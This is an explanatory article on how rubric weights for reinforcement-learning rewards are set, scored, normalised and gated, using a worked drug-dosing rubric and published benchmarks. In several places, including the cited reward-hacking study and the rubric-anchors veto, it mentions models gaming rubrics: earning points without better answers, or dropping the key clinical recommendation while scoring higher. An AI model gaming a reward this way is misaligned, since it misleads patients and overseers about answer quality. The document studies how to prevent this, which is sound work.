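# Turning statements of importance into rubric weights for reinforcement learning

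## How a weighted rubric becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short script can supply the reward by checking the answer against a key. No script can do that for a medical explanation or a piece of legal advice, where a response may be accurate but unreadable, or pleasant but wrong.

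For tasks like these, developers now often use a *rubric*: a list of weighted criteria for scoring responses to one prompt or a family of prompts. A *criterion* is a single statement about the response, such as "gives the correct dose". A *weight* is the number of points attached to a criterion, positive for things the author wants and negative for things the author doesn't want. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. A formula then combines the verdicts and weights into one number.

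Rubric weights reflect someone's opinion about what matters. A policy team may have said that accuracy counts for more than tone. The rubric's author has to turn that statement into numbers, such as 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and the training run uses only those numbers.

### Where the practice came from

No single paper introduced rubric rewards. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes a slow transition in which prompts for judge models became more detailed. An early step was Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback according to written principles. These principles were broad, such as choosing the less harmful response. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this left the model a great deal of discretion. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a refusal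 contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. They added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score, fitting the weights to ranked examples instead of choosing them by hand. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

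Mu and colleagues wrote one set of rules for each type of response they wanted. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025 to test finished models, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied prompt-specific rubrics to training. The researchers had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, then trained a small open model on the resulting rewards. On HealthBench, their best variant beat a baseline in which the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms. The gain was small over a baseline whose judge could also see a reference answer.

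The practice spread quickly after that. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen systems. Eight of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the same training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

### A rubric for dosing instructions

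Suppose a developer wants a model that uses a source document to explain a drug's dosing rules to patients. The rubric's author has been told that correctness matters more than style and that hallucination (stating things the source does not support) should be penalised twice as much. The author writes six criteria.

| Label | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the correct dose | +5 |
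| B | Names the main contraindication | +4 |
| S1 | Uses headings | +2 |
| S2 | Uses plain language | +2 |
| S3 | Is under 200 words | +2 |
| H | States a fact the source does not support | -10 |

The author evidently took "twice as much" to mean twice the five points for the dose. This is one of several possible readings, and the instruction does not make clear which is right.

### From the prompt to the verdicts

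A training step begins with the prompt, here the source document and a request to explain it. The model in training does not receive the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives only the user's message, and only the judge gets the criteria.

The model then writes several responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. Each response sampled during training is called a *rollout*. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt, as did Mahmoud and colleagues. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, reports 64.

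In the template of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge then grades all criteria in one call and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each. A criterion with several parts is met only if every part holds, but a list after "such as" or "including" is illustrative, and the response need not cover all of it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this sort of grading, prefer a separate call for each criterion, because when a judge grades many at once, its assessment of one tends to affect its verdicts on others. For 16 rollouts under the dosing rubric, the first method needs 16 calls and the second needs 96.

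A response loses ten points if it meets criterion H, so the judge must report only whether the statement is true of the response, not whether the response is good. Mahmoud and colleagues include examples of this in their template. For example, a concise answer does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose", so the right verdict is false. If a judge assessed quality instead, it would mark a faithful explanation as meeting H, and the explanation would lose ten points.

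Judges make mistakes, and a wrong verdict on a criterion changes the total by that criterion's weight. In the dosing rubric, a wrong verdict on headings moves the total by two points, and a wrong verdict on hallucination moves it by ten. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model that Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

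### Two scoring formulas

For example, one rollout gives the patient the right dose in 150 words of plain language under clear headings. It omits the contraindication and adds a claim that isn't in the source, that the tablets work best with breakfast. The judge therefore marks A, S1, S2, S3 and H as met and B as not met, and the weighted sum is 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 - 10 = 1 point.

A raw score has to be judged against the number of points available, because rubrics differ in length and in the size of their weights. Without normalisation, a prompt with thirty criteria would produce far larger rewards than a prompt with seven. There are two main ways to normalise the score when a rubric contains negative weights.

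Formula (a) is the one HealthBench uses. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, adopted it from there and wrote it out in full:

score (a) = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The positive weights in the dosing rubric add up to 15, so the rollout scores 1/15, or about 0.07. A perfect response scores 1. The worst possible response, which earns none of the positive points and hallucinates, scores -10/15, or about -0.67.

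Formula (b) comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. It gives credit for avoiding a negative criterion and divides by all the weights with their signs removed:

score (b) = (positive weights of criteria met + absolute values of the negative weights of criteria not met) ÷ (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

Here the denominator is 25. The rollout gets 11 points from A and the three style criteria but none from H, because it hallucinated, so it scores 11/25 = 0.44. This score always lies between 0 and 1. Without the line about breakfast, the same response would have scored 0.73 under formula (a) and 0.84 under formula (b).

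The scores 0.07 and 0.44 describe the same text under the same weights, though the first looks like a failure and the second like a mediocre pass. For any response to this prompt, score (b) equals 0.4 plus 0.6 times score (a), so the two formulas always rank responses in the same order. The constants depend only on how many positive and negative points the rubric contains. Akyürek and colleagues also propose a "min-normalized" score for comparing categories of criteria, which is algebraically identical to formula (b). The absolute score is not very reliable under either formula. An empty response scores 0.13 under formula (a) and 0.48 under formula (b), higher than the breakfast rollout both times, because it is under 200 words and invents nothing.

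Clipping, which replaces every score below zero with zero, can break the equivalence. Published accounts of formula (a) differ on where to clip. Akyürek and colleagues let a single response go negative and clip only the average over all prompts. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, gives pseudocode that clips each response, and Rao and Callison-Burch do the same in their framework. The choice may shift a leaderboard average a little, but clipping each response during training removes information. Under the dosing rubric, a rollout that hallucinates but gets the dose and the contraindication right, with no credit for style, totals -1 point. A rollout that hallucinates and gets everything else wrong totals -10. Clipping sets both scores to zero, so training does not favor the first.

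Gunjal and colleagues used a simpler formula than either, dividing the points earned by the sum of all weights. This works because they attached labels such as "Essential" to their criteria, gave every label a positive number and worded their pitfalls as things to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"). The formula would fail on the dosing rubric as it stands, because the -10 would shrink the denominator to 5 and a perfect response would score 3 instead of 1.

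A rubric reward doesn't have to use hand-set weights. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally and takes the fraction satisfied as the reward. If H were reworded as "states no fact the source does not support", the breakfast rollout would satisfy four of six criteria and score 0.67, and an invented medical claim would lower the score exactly as much as missing headings. In the best-performing variant in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the judge read the whole rubric, with its importance labels, and gave a single overall rating from 1 to 10. They found fixed weighted sums brittle and hard to tune by comparison, but reasonably argue for keeping them because they offer control and interpretability. Anybody can recompute a weighted sum and see which criterion moved it, whereas a single rating doesn't show how the judge traded the criteria off against each other.

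### Comparison within the group, and the update

GRPO does not use the normalised score directly. It first converts each rollout's reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse the rollout did than the others for the same prompt. With r₁ to r_G as the rewards of the G rollouts in the group, *DeepSeekMath* defines it as

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ - mean of r₁…r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁…r_G)

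A group of four rollouts is enough to see it work.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Score (a) | Score (b) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and faithful | A, B, S1, S2, S3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.43 |
| Correct, but long, dense and without headings | A, B | 0.60 | 0.76 | +0.25 |
| Well presented, but no dose or contraindication | S1, S2, S3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | -0.35 |
| The breakfast rollout | A, S1, S2, S3, H | 0.07 | 0.44 | -1.33 |

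The two formulas share one advantage column because they give identical advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the constant 0.4 that separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.6. So for GRPO in this form, without clipping, the model learns the same thing from a prompt under formula (a) as under formula (b). A method that subtracted the mean but skipped the division would keep the factor, so its updates would be smaller under formula (b). A weight's influence also depends on how the rollouts differ, because a criterion that every rollout in the group meets adds the same amount to each of them and cancels out.

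In the last step, the algorithm updates the model by raising the probability of text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it in those with a negative one. A penalty term discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't use the six separate verdicts. In the breakfast rollout, the algorithm pushes down the sentence with the correct dose as hard as it pushes down the invented claim. Training can separate the two only over many rollouts, because correct doses also appear in rollouts that do well, while invented claims, at ten points each, mostly appear in rollouts that do badly.

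Each medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues repeatedly applied weights fixed before the run began, scoring about a million responses (12,519 training prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data).

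## What "matters more" and "twice as much" require of the weights

The weights in the dosing rubric came from two statements: correctness matters more than style, and hallucination should be penalised twice as much. Each statement can be read in several ways that call for different weights.

Each reading can be restated as a claim about which of two responses should score higher. That claim then becomes an inequality between weights, which a rubric author can check by hand before training starts.

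### Readings of "correctness matters more than style"

The correctness criteria in the dosing rubric are A (the dose, 5 points) and B (the contraindication, 4 points). The three style criteria are worth 2 points each. We set H aside for now because a separate sentence covers hallucination.

| Reading | Which response should win | Constraint | Dosing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item by item | One that gains a correctness criterion and gives up a style criterion | Smallest correctness weight > largest style weight | 4 > 2, holds |
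| Totals | A fully correct response with no style, over a stylish one with nothing correct | Sum of correctness weights > sum of style weights | 9 > 6, holds |
| Strict priority | One that meets an extra correctness criterion, however stylish its rival | Smallest correctness weight > sum of style weights | 4 > 6, fails |

*Strict priority* means that no amount of a less important quality makes up for failing a more important one. Weights that satisfy it also satisfy the item-by-item and totals readings, but weights can satisfy either of those without satisfying the other. For example, adding two style criteria at 2 points each would raise the style total to 10 and violate the totals reading, even though every correctness criterion would still outweigh every style criterion.

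The failure in the last row has consequences for patients. Suppose a response names the contraindication, uses headings and plain language, and is short, but gives an adult the children's dose. Suppose also that the judge doesn't mark H, because the source does contain that dose. The response fails only A and earns 10 of the 15 positive points. A second response gives the right dose and the contraindication in long, dense prose without headings and earns 9, so training would favour the response with the wrong dose.

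Cutting each style criterion to 1 point fixes this. The wrong-dose response now earns 7 of 12 points, and the correct, unstyled one earns 9. A well-styled response that omits the contraindication earns 8, so it also scores below the correct one.

Even with the smaller style weights, a response with the right dose and nothing else earns 5, while a response with the contraindication and all three style points earns 7. Each fails one correctness criterion, so the constraint in the table doesn't determine which should score higher. An author who ranks the dose above the contraindication, and both above style, needs every weight to exceed the sum of all the weights ranked below it. Weights of 8 for A, 4 for B and 1 for each style criterion meet this requirement. Ten strictly ranked criteria need a top weight 512 times the bottom one, and HealthBench's scale can fit only four (1, 2, 4 and 8) if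 authors keep to whole numbers up to 10.

Papers tend to state a priority in strong words and then implement one of the weaker readings. Gunjal and colleagues write that factual correctness "must outweigh" secondary aspects such as stylistic clarity. Their weighted-sum variant gives each Essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each Important one 0.7 and each Optional one 0.3. One Essential criterion therefore outweighs one Optional criterion, but four Optional criteria (1.2) or two Important ones (1.4) outweigh it. Either combination could easily occur in a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.

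*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, uses stronger wording. Its instructions to the rubric-writing model rank faithfulness to the image far above consistent reasoning, with a double "greater than" sign, and reasoning above following instructions. The weights don't enforce this order, because a criterion of any of the three types can carry from 1 to 5 points, so a formatting criterion can outweigh one about a visual fact. Instead, the instructions ask for a majority of the criteria to concern faithfulness. Of the 352,938 criteria in the resulting dataset, 59.3% concern faithfulness, 28.7% reasoning and 11.9% instructions, so "far above" became a ratio of about two faithfulness criteria to each reasoning criterion.

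Strict priority isn't always the right reading, however, because it ranks an accurate answer that the patient can't follow above a clear answer that leaves out one minor caution. Most authors would probably accept that ranking if the clear answer failed on the dose, but probably not if it failed only on the least important fact in a long rubric. The sentence may therefore need a different reading for different correctness criteria.

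### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an *exchange rate* that gives how much of one criterion offsets the loss of another. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that missing a required element changes the reward by exactly that element's weighted contribution. In the dosing rubric, the dose carries as much weight as two and a half style criteria, so a response that misses the dose can recover the whole loss by meeting all three style criteria. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change this, because normalisation removes the common factor.

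Decision analysis, the study of choices between options that are good in different respects, calls this quantity a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as how much an option must gain on one objective to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. A rubric author who assigns weights of 5 and 2 has made such a trade-off, even if unintentionally.

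The exchange rate between criteria can be very unfavourable to the one that matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, tested this without any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them with a weighted sum. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A response could therefore omit the clinical decision, mention one more item, and score much higher.

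The study explains that a weighted sum gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to satisfy. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while reminding the patient to drink water is easy. If the two carry equal weights, maximising expected reward gives the model no incentive to work on the harder one. The rubric's weights should reflect value to the patient, but training also responds to how easily the model can earn each point.

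### Twice as much as what?

The dosing rubric's author took "twice as much" to mean twice the credit for the dose. The table shows the weight under this and other readings, and the total for a response that hallucinates but meets every other criterion.

| H costs twice... | Weight of H | Total for the otherwise perfect response |
|---|---|---|
| the credit for the contraindication (4) | -8 | 7 |
| the credit for the dose (5) | -10 | 5 |
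| the credit for both correctness criteria (9) | -18 | -3 |
| its own present weight (-10) | -20 | -5 |

Another natural reading is "twice the other penalties". This reading doesn't determine a weight for H in the dosing rubric, because H is the only penalty. If the author added a criterion worth -3 for recommending a brand, H would become -6, and the response in the table would total 9.

The choice among these weights affects how responses rank as well as how severely a hallucination is penalized. An empty response earns 2 points because it is under 200 words. A response that hallucinates but is otherwise perfect scores higher than the empty one at a weight of -8 or -10, ties with it at -13, and scores lower at -18 or -20. The author can therefore ask the policy team, without using numbers, whether a patient should get no answer at all or a complete and readable answer with one invented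 claim. The reply narrows the choice of weight more than "twice as much" does.

Strict priority has a similar test. The rubric's positive points total 15, so if H deducts more than 15, a hallucinating response scores below zero no matter which positive criteria it meets. At the author's weight of -10, neither style nor the two correctness criteria can offset a hallucination alone, but together they can.

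The sentence also doesn't specify whether the penalty applies per response or per false claim. H is either met or not met, so a response with one invented fact loses 10 points and a response with six loses the same 10. On the per-claim reading, a response with three invented facts loses 30 points, and the otherwise perfect response totals -15. A single met-or-not-met criterion can't capture the number of false claims, but an author can approximate it with several, such as "states at least one unsupported fact", "at least two" and "at least three", at -10 each. With counting, though, a longer answer contains more claims and so has more chances to lose points, which might teach a model to say less.

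Finally, someone might mean that hallucination should have twice as large a share of the score. A criterion's *scoring mass* is its absolute weight divided by the sum of all absolute weights in the rubric. For H this is 10/25, or 40%. Doubling the weight to -20 raises the scoring mass only to 57%, because the denominator grows too. Doubling the scoring mass to 80% would take a weight of -60.

### Importance depends on the range

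Decision analysts would object to both sentences on more general grounds. In their standard model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in the 1970s, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

value = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v measures one attribute on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight is therefore the worth of moving from the worst outcome to the best, and it has no definite meaning unless both are stated. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* gives the resulting rule that, other things being equal, an attribute with a greater range of outcomes should have a greater weight.

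Suppose, for example, that each extra word burdens the reader by the same small amount. If the answers being compared run from 100 to 300 words and that difference is worth 2 points, then the difference in a set running from 100 to 1,000 words should be worth 9. The points increase because the range of lengths is wider, even though brevity is valued as much as before.

People who rate importance directly tend to ignore the range over which each criterion can vary. Swing weighting, a method associated with Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron, tries to prevent this by making them state the range before they give a number. The rubric's author imagines a response that is at its worst on every criterion and asks which single improvement, from worst to best, would be worth most. That improvement gets 100 points, and the author rates the others against it.

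Much of the objection doesn't apply when a judge marks a criterion as met or not met, because the criterion then has only two levels and its wording defines both. The 5 points for A are the value of going from a response that doesn't give the correct dose to one that does. The author can compare this swing directly with the swing from no headings to headings.

But "not met" often covers a wide range of failures. A response fails A and loses 5 points whether it leaves out the dose, rounds it slightly, or gives ten times the right amount. Similarly, a response of 201 words fails S3 just as one of 2,000 words does. The author has to decide which failure the weight should reflect, or write a separate criterion for the dangerous one.

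Rewording a criterion can also change its swing without changing its weight. If the author relaxes S3's limit from 200 words to 1,000, only very long responses fail, so a failure is worse than before and two points may be too few. More responses also earn the points, and nothing in the rubric will prompt the author to reconsider the weight.

The objection still applies fully to the original sentence, because "correctness" and "style" are categories of criteria. Their ranges depend on which criteria the author happened to include, here 9 points for correctness and 6 for style. Adding a fourth style criterion would raise style's range to 8 points, even though the policy had not changed.

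It also applies to criteria that earn partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on tasks such as reading text in images, where a program can score how closely an answer matches the target. They note that an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly affects which response ranks higher. They therefore stretch the scores within each group of rollouts before applying the weights. If the scores in a group run from 0.90 to 0.99 and all lie above the method's threshold, the stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1. For a criterion worth 5 points, the gap between the best and worst responses grows from 0.45 points to 2.5.

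This makes the ranking sharper but also changes the exchange rate. By the decision analysts' rule, a criterion rescaled to a narrow local range should get a smaller weight, but Yu and colleagues leave the weight unchanged. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. The gap between one misread word and ten may deserve 2.5 points. If the gap were between one and two, the stretched scores would be the same, but 2.5 points would be hard to justify.

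### Gates as another way to encode strict priority

An author who wants one criterion to take strict priority over many minor ones has to make the minor weights very small or the major weight very large. The alternative is a *gate*, a rule outside the weighted sum that caps or cancels the score when a given criterion fails. A gate doesn't need a carefully chosen weight, and it keeps working when someone adds another minor criterion.

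In the simplest version, a failure cancels everything. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, call this a veto. They treat the plain weighted sum as a baseline, and let failure on a non-negotiable dimension wipe out the reward from all the others. Their example of such a dimension is a check for reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. *CARE* (2026) writes a veto of this sort as a multiplication:

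gated reward = weighted reward × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Each v corresponds to one hard constraint and is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if it violates it. A single violation makes the product zero, regardless of how the response scores on the other criteria.

Tian and colleagues use both approaches in one rubric. In their instructions, they call an Essential criterion the "validity floor" of a response and describe a response that violates it as functionally useless. But in the reward formula, an Essential criterion only adds its share of the points, so a response can make up for missing it by meeting other criteria. The veto applies instead to criteria labeled Pitfall, which cover common mistakes and hallucinations. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. The rubric writer still has to weight each pitfall -1 or -2, but the veto removes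 the same credit with either weight.

Yu and colleagues base their gate on the essential criteria themselves. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1. The total becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. They give essential criteria strict priority because, in a weighted sum, strong performance on additional criteria could offset failure on essential ones.

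A gate can also apply to only part of a rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, groups its criteria into dimensions. A response that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score on that criterion's dimension only. The dimension scores then enter a weighted sum with fixed weights between 0 and 3, so the response can still make up the loss on other dimensions. The gate therefore enforces strict priority within a dimension but not across the whole rubric.

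*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares heavier weights with gate-like rules most directly. It measures appropriateness with physician-written criteria that the researchers held out from training. A small open model scored 54.1 on this measure before training and 26.0 after training on a weighted sum. The score was 25.3 when the researchers tripled the weights of the criteria tagged as critical, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. It was 34.9 when they instead kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, giving points only if every criterion in a group was met.

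The result is weaker evidence against weights than it looks, because tripling fell far short of strict priority. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. In a rubric of 25 criteria with equal starting weights, tripling would make each of the three or so critical criteria worth 3 points, while the ordinary criteria would total about 16. The experiment shows that item-by-item priority didn't protect the critical criteria, but it didn't include weights large enough for strict priority.

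It also does not prove that all-or-nothing scoring caused the improvement. A variant with rewritten groups and an added statement of what makes each group fail reached 36.8, but the same groups with partial credit reached 36.3. A variant with a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score reached 36.7. All three remained far below the untrained model. The study's conclusion is only that scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores made the model worse.

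### What a gate costs

Suppose the author scores each of the four dosing rollouts from the previous section as zero unless it gives the dose, names the contraindication and avoids hallucination. A rollout that meets only one or two of these conditions then gets no partial credit.

| Rollout | Score (a), weighted sum | Advantage | Score (a), gated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and faithful | 1.00 | +1.43 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
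| Correct, but long, dense and without headings | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.60 | +0.47 |
| Well presented, but no dose or contraindication | 0.40 | -0.35 | 0 | -0.94 |
| The breakfast rollout | 0.07 | -1.33 | 0 | -0.94 |

The gate pushes down the rollout with no dose much harder, as the author wanted. But it no longer distinguishes that rollout from the one with an invented claim, and the invented claim now penalizes the breakfast rollout less than under the weighted sum. Under formula (a), a gate that sets scores to zero also raises negative totals, as clipping does, so it should cap the score at zero and leave negative totals unchanged.

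If every rollout in a group fails the gate, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing unit, about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards. Appropriateness held up at 36.9, but the score on the ordinary HealthBench criteria was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when the rubric had several units.

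The study also gives a formula for how grouping changes the incentive to improve. If a model meets the criteria independently of one another, then as it becomes more likely to meet one of them, its expected reward rises at a rate equal to the group's weight times the probability that it meets the rest. Suppose A, B and the avoidance of H form one group, worth 5 + 4 + 10 = 19 points. If the model names the contraindication half the time and avoids hallucination nine times in ten, then learning to give the right dose is worth 19 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 8.6 points. If it names the contraindication only one time in ten, the same skill is worth 1.7 points, less than the 5 it earned in the weighted sum. A strict gate therefore adds the least reward for improvement when a model still fails most of the requirements.

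A narrower gate would preserve partial credit for correctness. The author could keep the original weights and count the style points only when the response meets both A and B. The stylish response with the children's dose would then earn 4 points instead of 10, and the correct but dense one would still earn 9. Yu and colleagues also want additional criteria to refine the score only after the essential ones are satisfied, but their formula cancels the essential points as well.

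A gate's other drawback is that the whole score can depend on a single verdict. If the judge wrongly marks the contraindication as missing, the response loses 4 of 15 points under a weighted sum and all 15 under a gate. Suppose a response deserves to pass three gated criteria, and errors are independent and equally common across them. Of the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared, GPT-OSS-120B (92% agreement in medicine) would get all three verdicts right only 78% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini (83%) only 57%.

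Experts can also disagree about some verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked the judge it used for evaluation against physicians' labels on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The judge's balanced F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.62, and the average physician's was only 0.65. On the criteria for complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. A gate on such a criterion cancels the whole reward over a point that doctors often disagree about.

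Tian and colleagues retry a failed call to the judge up to three times, and if no verdict arrives, they don't apply the veto. This doesn't prevent wrong verdicts, and their rubric judge reads the response and the criterion without seeing the image. RUBAS and the method of Yu and colleagues reduce the risk of wrong verdicts by using programs for many checks. A program can reliably check whether an agent called the correct tool or whether an answer gives the right time, so a gate is easier to defend for those criteria. In the dosing rubric, a program might compare the dose with the source, but H would still depend on the judge's reading.

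## The point scales and importance labels that authors use

A gate covers a few criteria at most, and the influence of the others depends on their weights. Most projects give rubric authors a scale for these weights, usually with a short description of each level. These descriptions largely determine how many points a "critical" or "nice to have" criterion gets.

### What the instructions tell authors

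PRBench (Akyürek et al.) uses HealthBench's range of -10 to +10 points, in whole numbers excluding zero, and splits it into six labelled bands. The lawyers and finance professionals who write its criteria choose the label before the number. A criterion is "Critically Important" (8 to 10 points) if a response without it would fail to address the prompt adequately. "Important" criteria (4 to 7) add depth, accuracy or completeness, and "Slightly Important" ones (1 to 3) are optional improvements. The negative bands run from minor tangents (-1 to -3) to errors that make a response invalid, harmful or unethical (-8 to -10).

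*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. It keeps the six labels but gives each a single number from -3 to +3, again without zero. The instructions describe a +3 criterion as one "without which the response is fundamentally flawed or incomplete". A +2 criterion is a key feature of a strong response, and a +1 is a "nice-to-have" detail.

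*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write long reports, uses almost the same descriptions on a scale from -5 to +5. It also labels criteria worth 4 or 5 points in either direction mandatory and the rest optional. Its rubric writers have strong backgrounds in science or engineering but needn't specialise in the prompt's subject. Researchers at the annotation company Scale AI worked on PRBench, MoReBench, ResearchRubrics and *Rubrics as Rewards*, which probably explains the shared vocabulary.

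Another benchmark of research agents, ResearcherBench, uses only three weight levels. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, experienced AI researchers gave each criterion a weight from 1 ("nice-to-have") to 3 ("core finding").

Other projects let authors choose from a finer range. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, annotators give each criterion a weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also label each criterion "must have" or "nice to have". The judge sees this label, but the scoring formula doesn't use it, so a must-have criterion could carry less weight than a nice-to-have one.

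In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a language model to set the weights. For each instruction, the model reads several answers of varying quality, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each resulting requirement an "importance" from 0 to 100. The researchers produced checklists for 130,000 instructions this way.

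| Scale | Range | Who assigns | Top positive level | Bottom positive level | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | -10 to +10 | Physicians | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| PRBench | -10 to +10 | Lawyers, finance professionals | Critically important, 8–10 | Slightly important, 1–3 | 2.7 to 10 |
| ResearchRubrics | -5 to +5 | Writers with science or engineering backgrounds | Critically important, 4–5 | Slightly important, 1 | 4 to 5 |
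| MoReBench | -3 to +3 | Moral philosophy experts | Critically important, 3 | Slightly important, 1 | 3 |
| ResearcherBench | 1 to 3 | AI researchers | Core finding, 3 | Nice-to-have, 1 | 3 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, rubric-writing prompt | 1 to 5; pitfalls -1 or -2 | Language model | Essential, 5 | Optional, 1–2 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, training run | 0.3 to 1.0 | Researchers, by label | Essential, 1.0 | Optional, 0.3 | 3.3 |
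| LifeSearch | 0 to 1 | Annotators | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 0 to 100 | Language model | 100 | 1 | 100 |

When a scale allows zero, the last column uses the smallest whole step above it, because a criterion with zero weight doesn't affect the score.

### One word, several exchange rates

Suppose a policy team calls the correct dose critical and headings nice to have. The dose gets three times the weight of headings on MoReBench's scale, four or five times on the scale of Sharma and colleagues, and 2.7 to 10 times on PRBench's, depending on which weights the author picks within each band. In a rubric with only the dose and three nice-to-have style criteria, a ratio of three to one produces a tie between a response that meets only the style criteria and one that gives only the dose. At ten to one, the response with the dose scores much higher.

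The weight given to "important" varies just as much. An important criterion has two thirds the weight of a critically important one in MoReBench, 0.4 to 0.75 times the weight in ResearchRubrics, and 0.4 to 0.88 times the weight in PRBench.

Authors don't always keep to the bands either. Akyürek and colleagues print a sample rubric for a finance question about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum. Two of its criteria are labeled "Important" but are worth 8 and 9 points, which fall in the next band up.

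The same rubric has four critically important criteria at 10 points each, out of a total of 124. A response could fail all four and still earn 84 points, a score of 0.68. Such a response doesn't adequately address the prompt, by the label's definition, but it would score higher than the 0.51 that the best model Akyürek and colleagues tested averaged on the finance tasks.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their mandatory criteria, writing that a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. The rubric's author considers these criteria mandatory, but the formula only gives them weights of 4 or 5.

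### How the numbers changed in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues changed the points for their labels between writing the rubrics and training. Their prompt for medical rubrics assigns 5 points to an Essential criterion, meaning a critical fact or safety check without which the response is invalid. Important criteria get 3 or 4 points, and Optional ones get 1 or 2. A Pitfall, which covers a common mistake or omission, gets -1 or -2. The prompt for science rubrics has the same overall limits but doesn't specify points for each of the three positive labels.

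For the weighted-sum variant, Gunjal and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the points with 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional, and gave a response 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. The new weights for Important and Optional are the midpoints of their old ranges divided by 5. Relative to an Essential criterion, only the Pitfall weight changed substantively, from between 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.9. They don't explain the change.

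Pitfalls make up 13% of the roughly 155,000 medical criteria. Ignoring signs, they account for 16% of all the points in the dataset under the numbers used in training, but would account for about 6% if each label had the midpoint of its range in the prompt.

The higher figure may be closer to what a doctor would want. One sample rubric concerns a patient with severe acidosis, for whom the full calculated dose of sodium bicarbonate would be a dangerous overcorrection. Recommending the safe dose is worth 5 points, but the pitfall for recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk is worth only -1.

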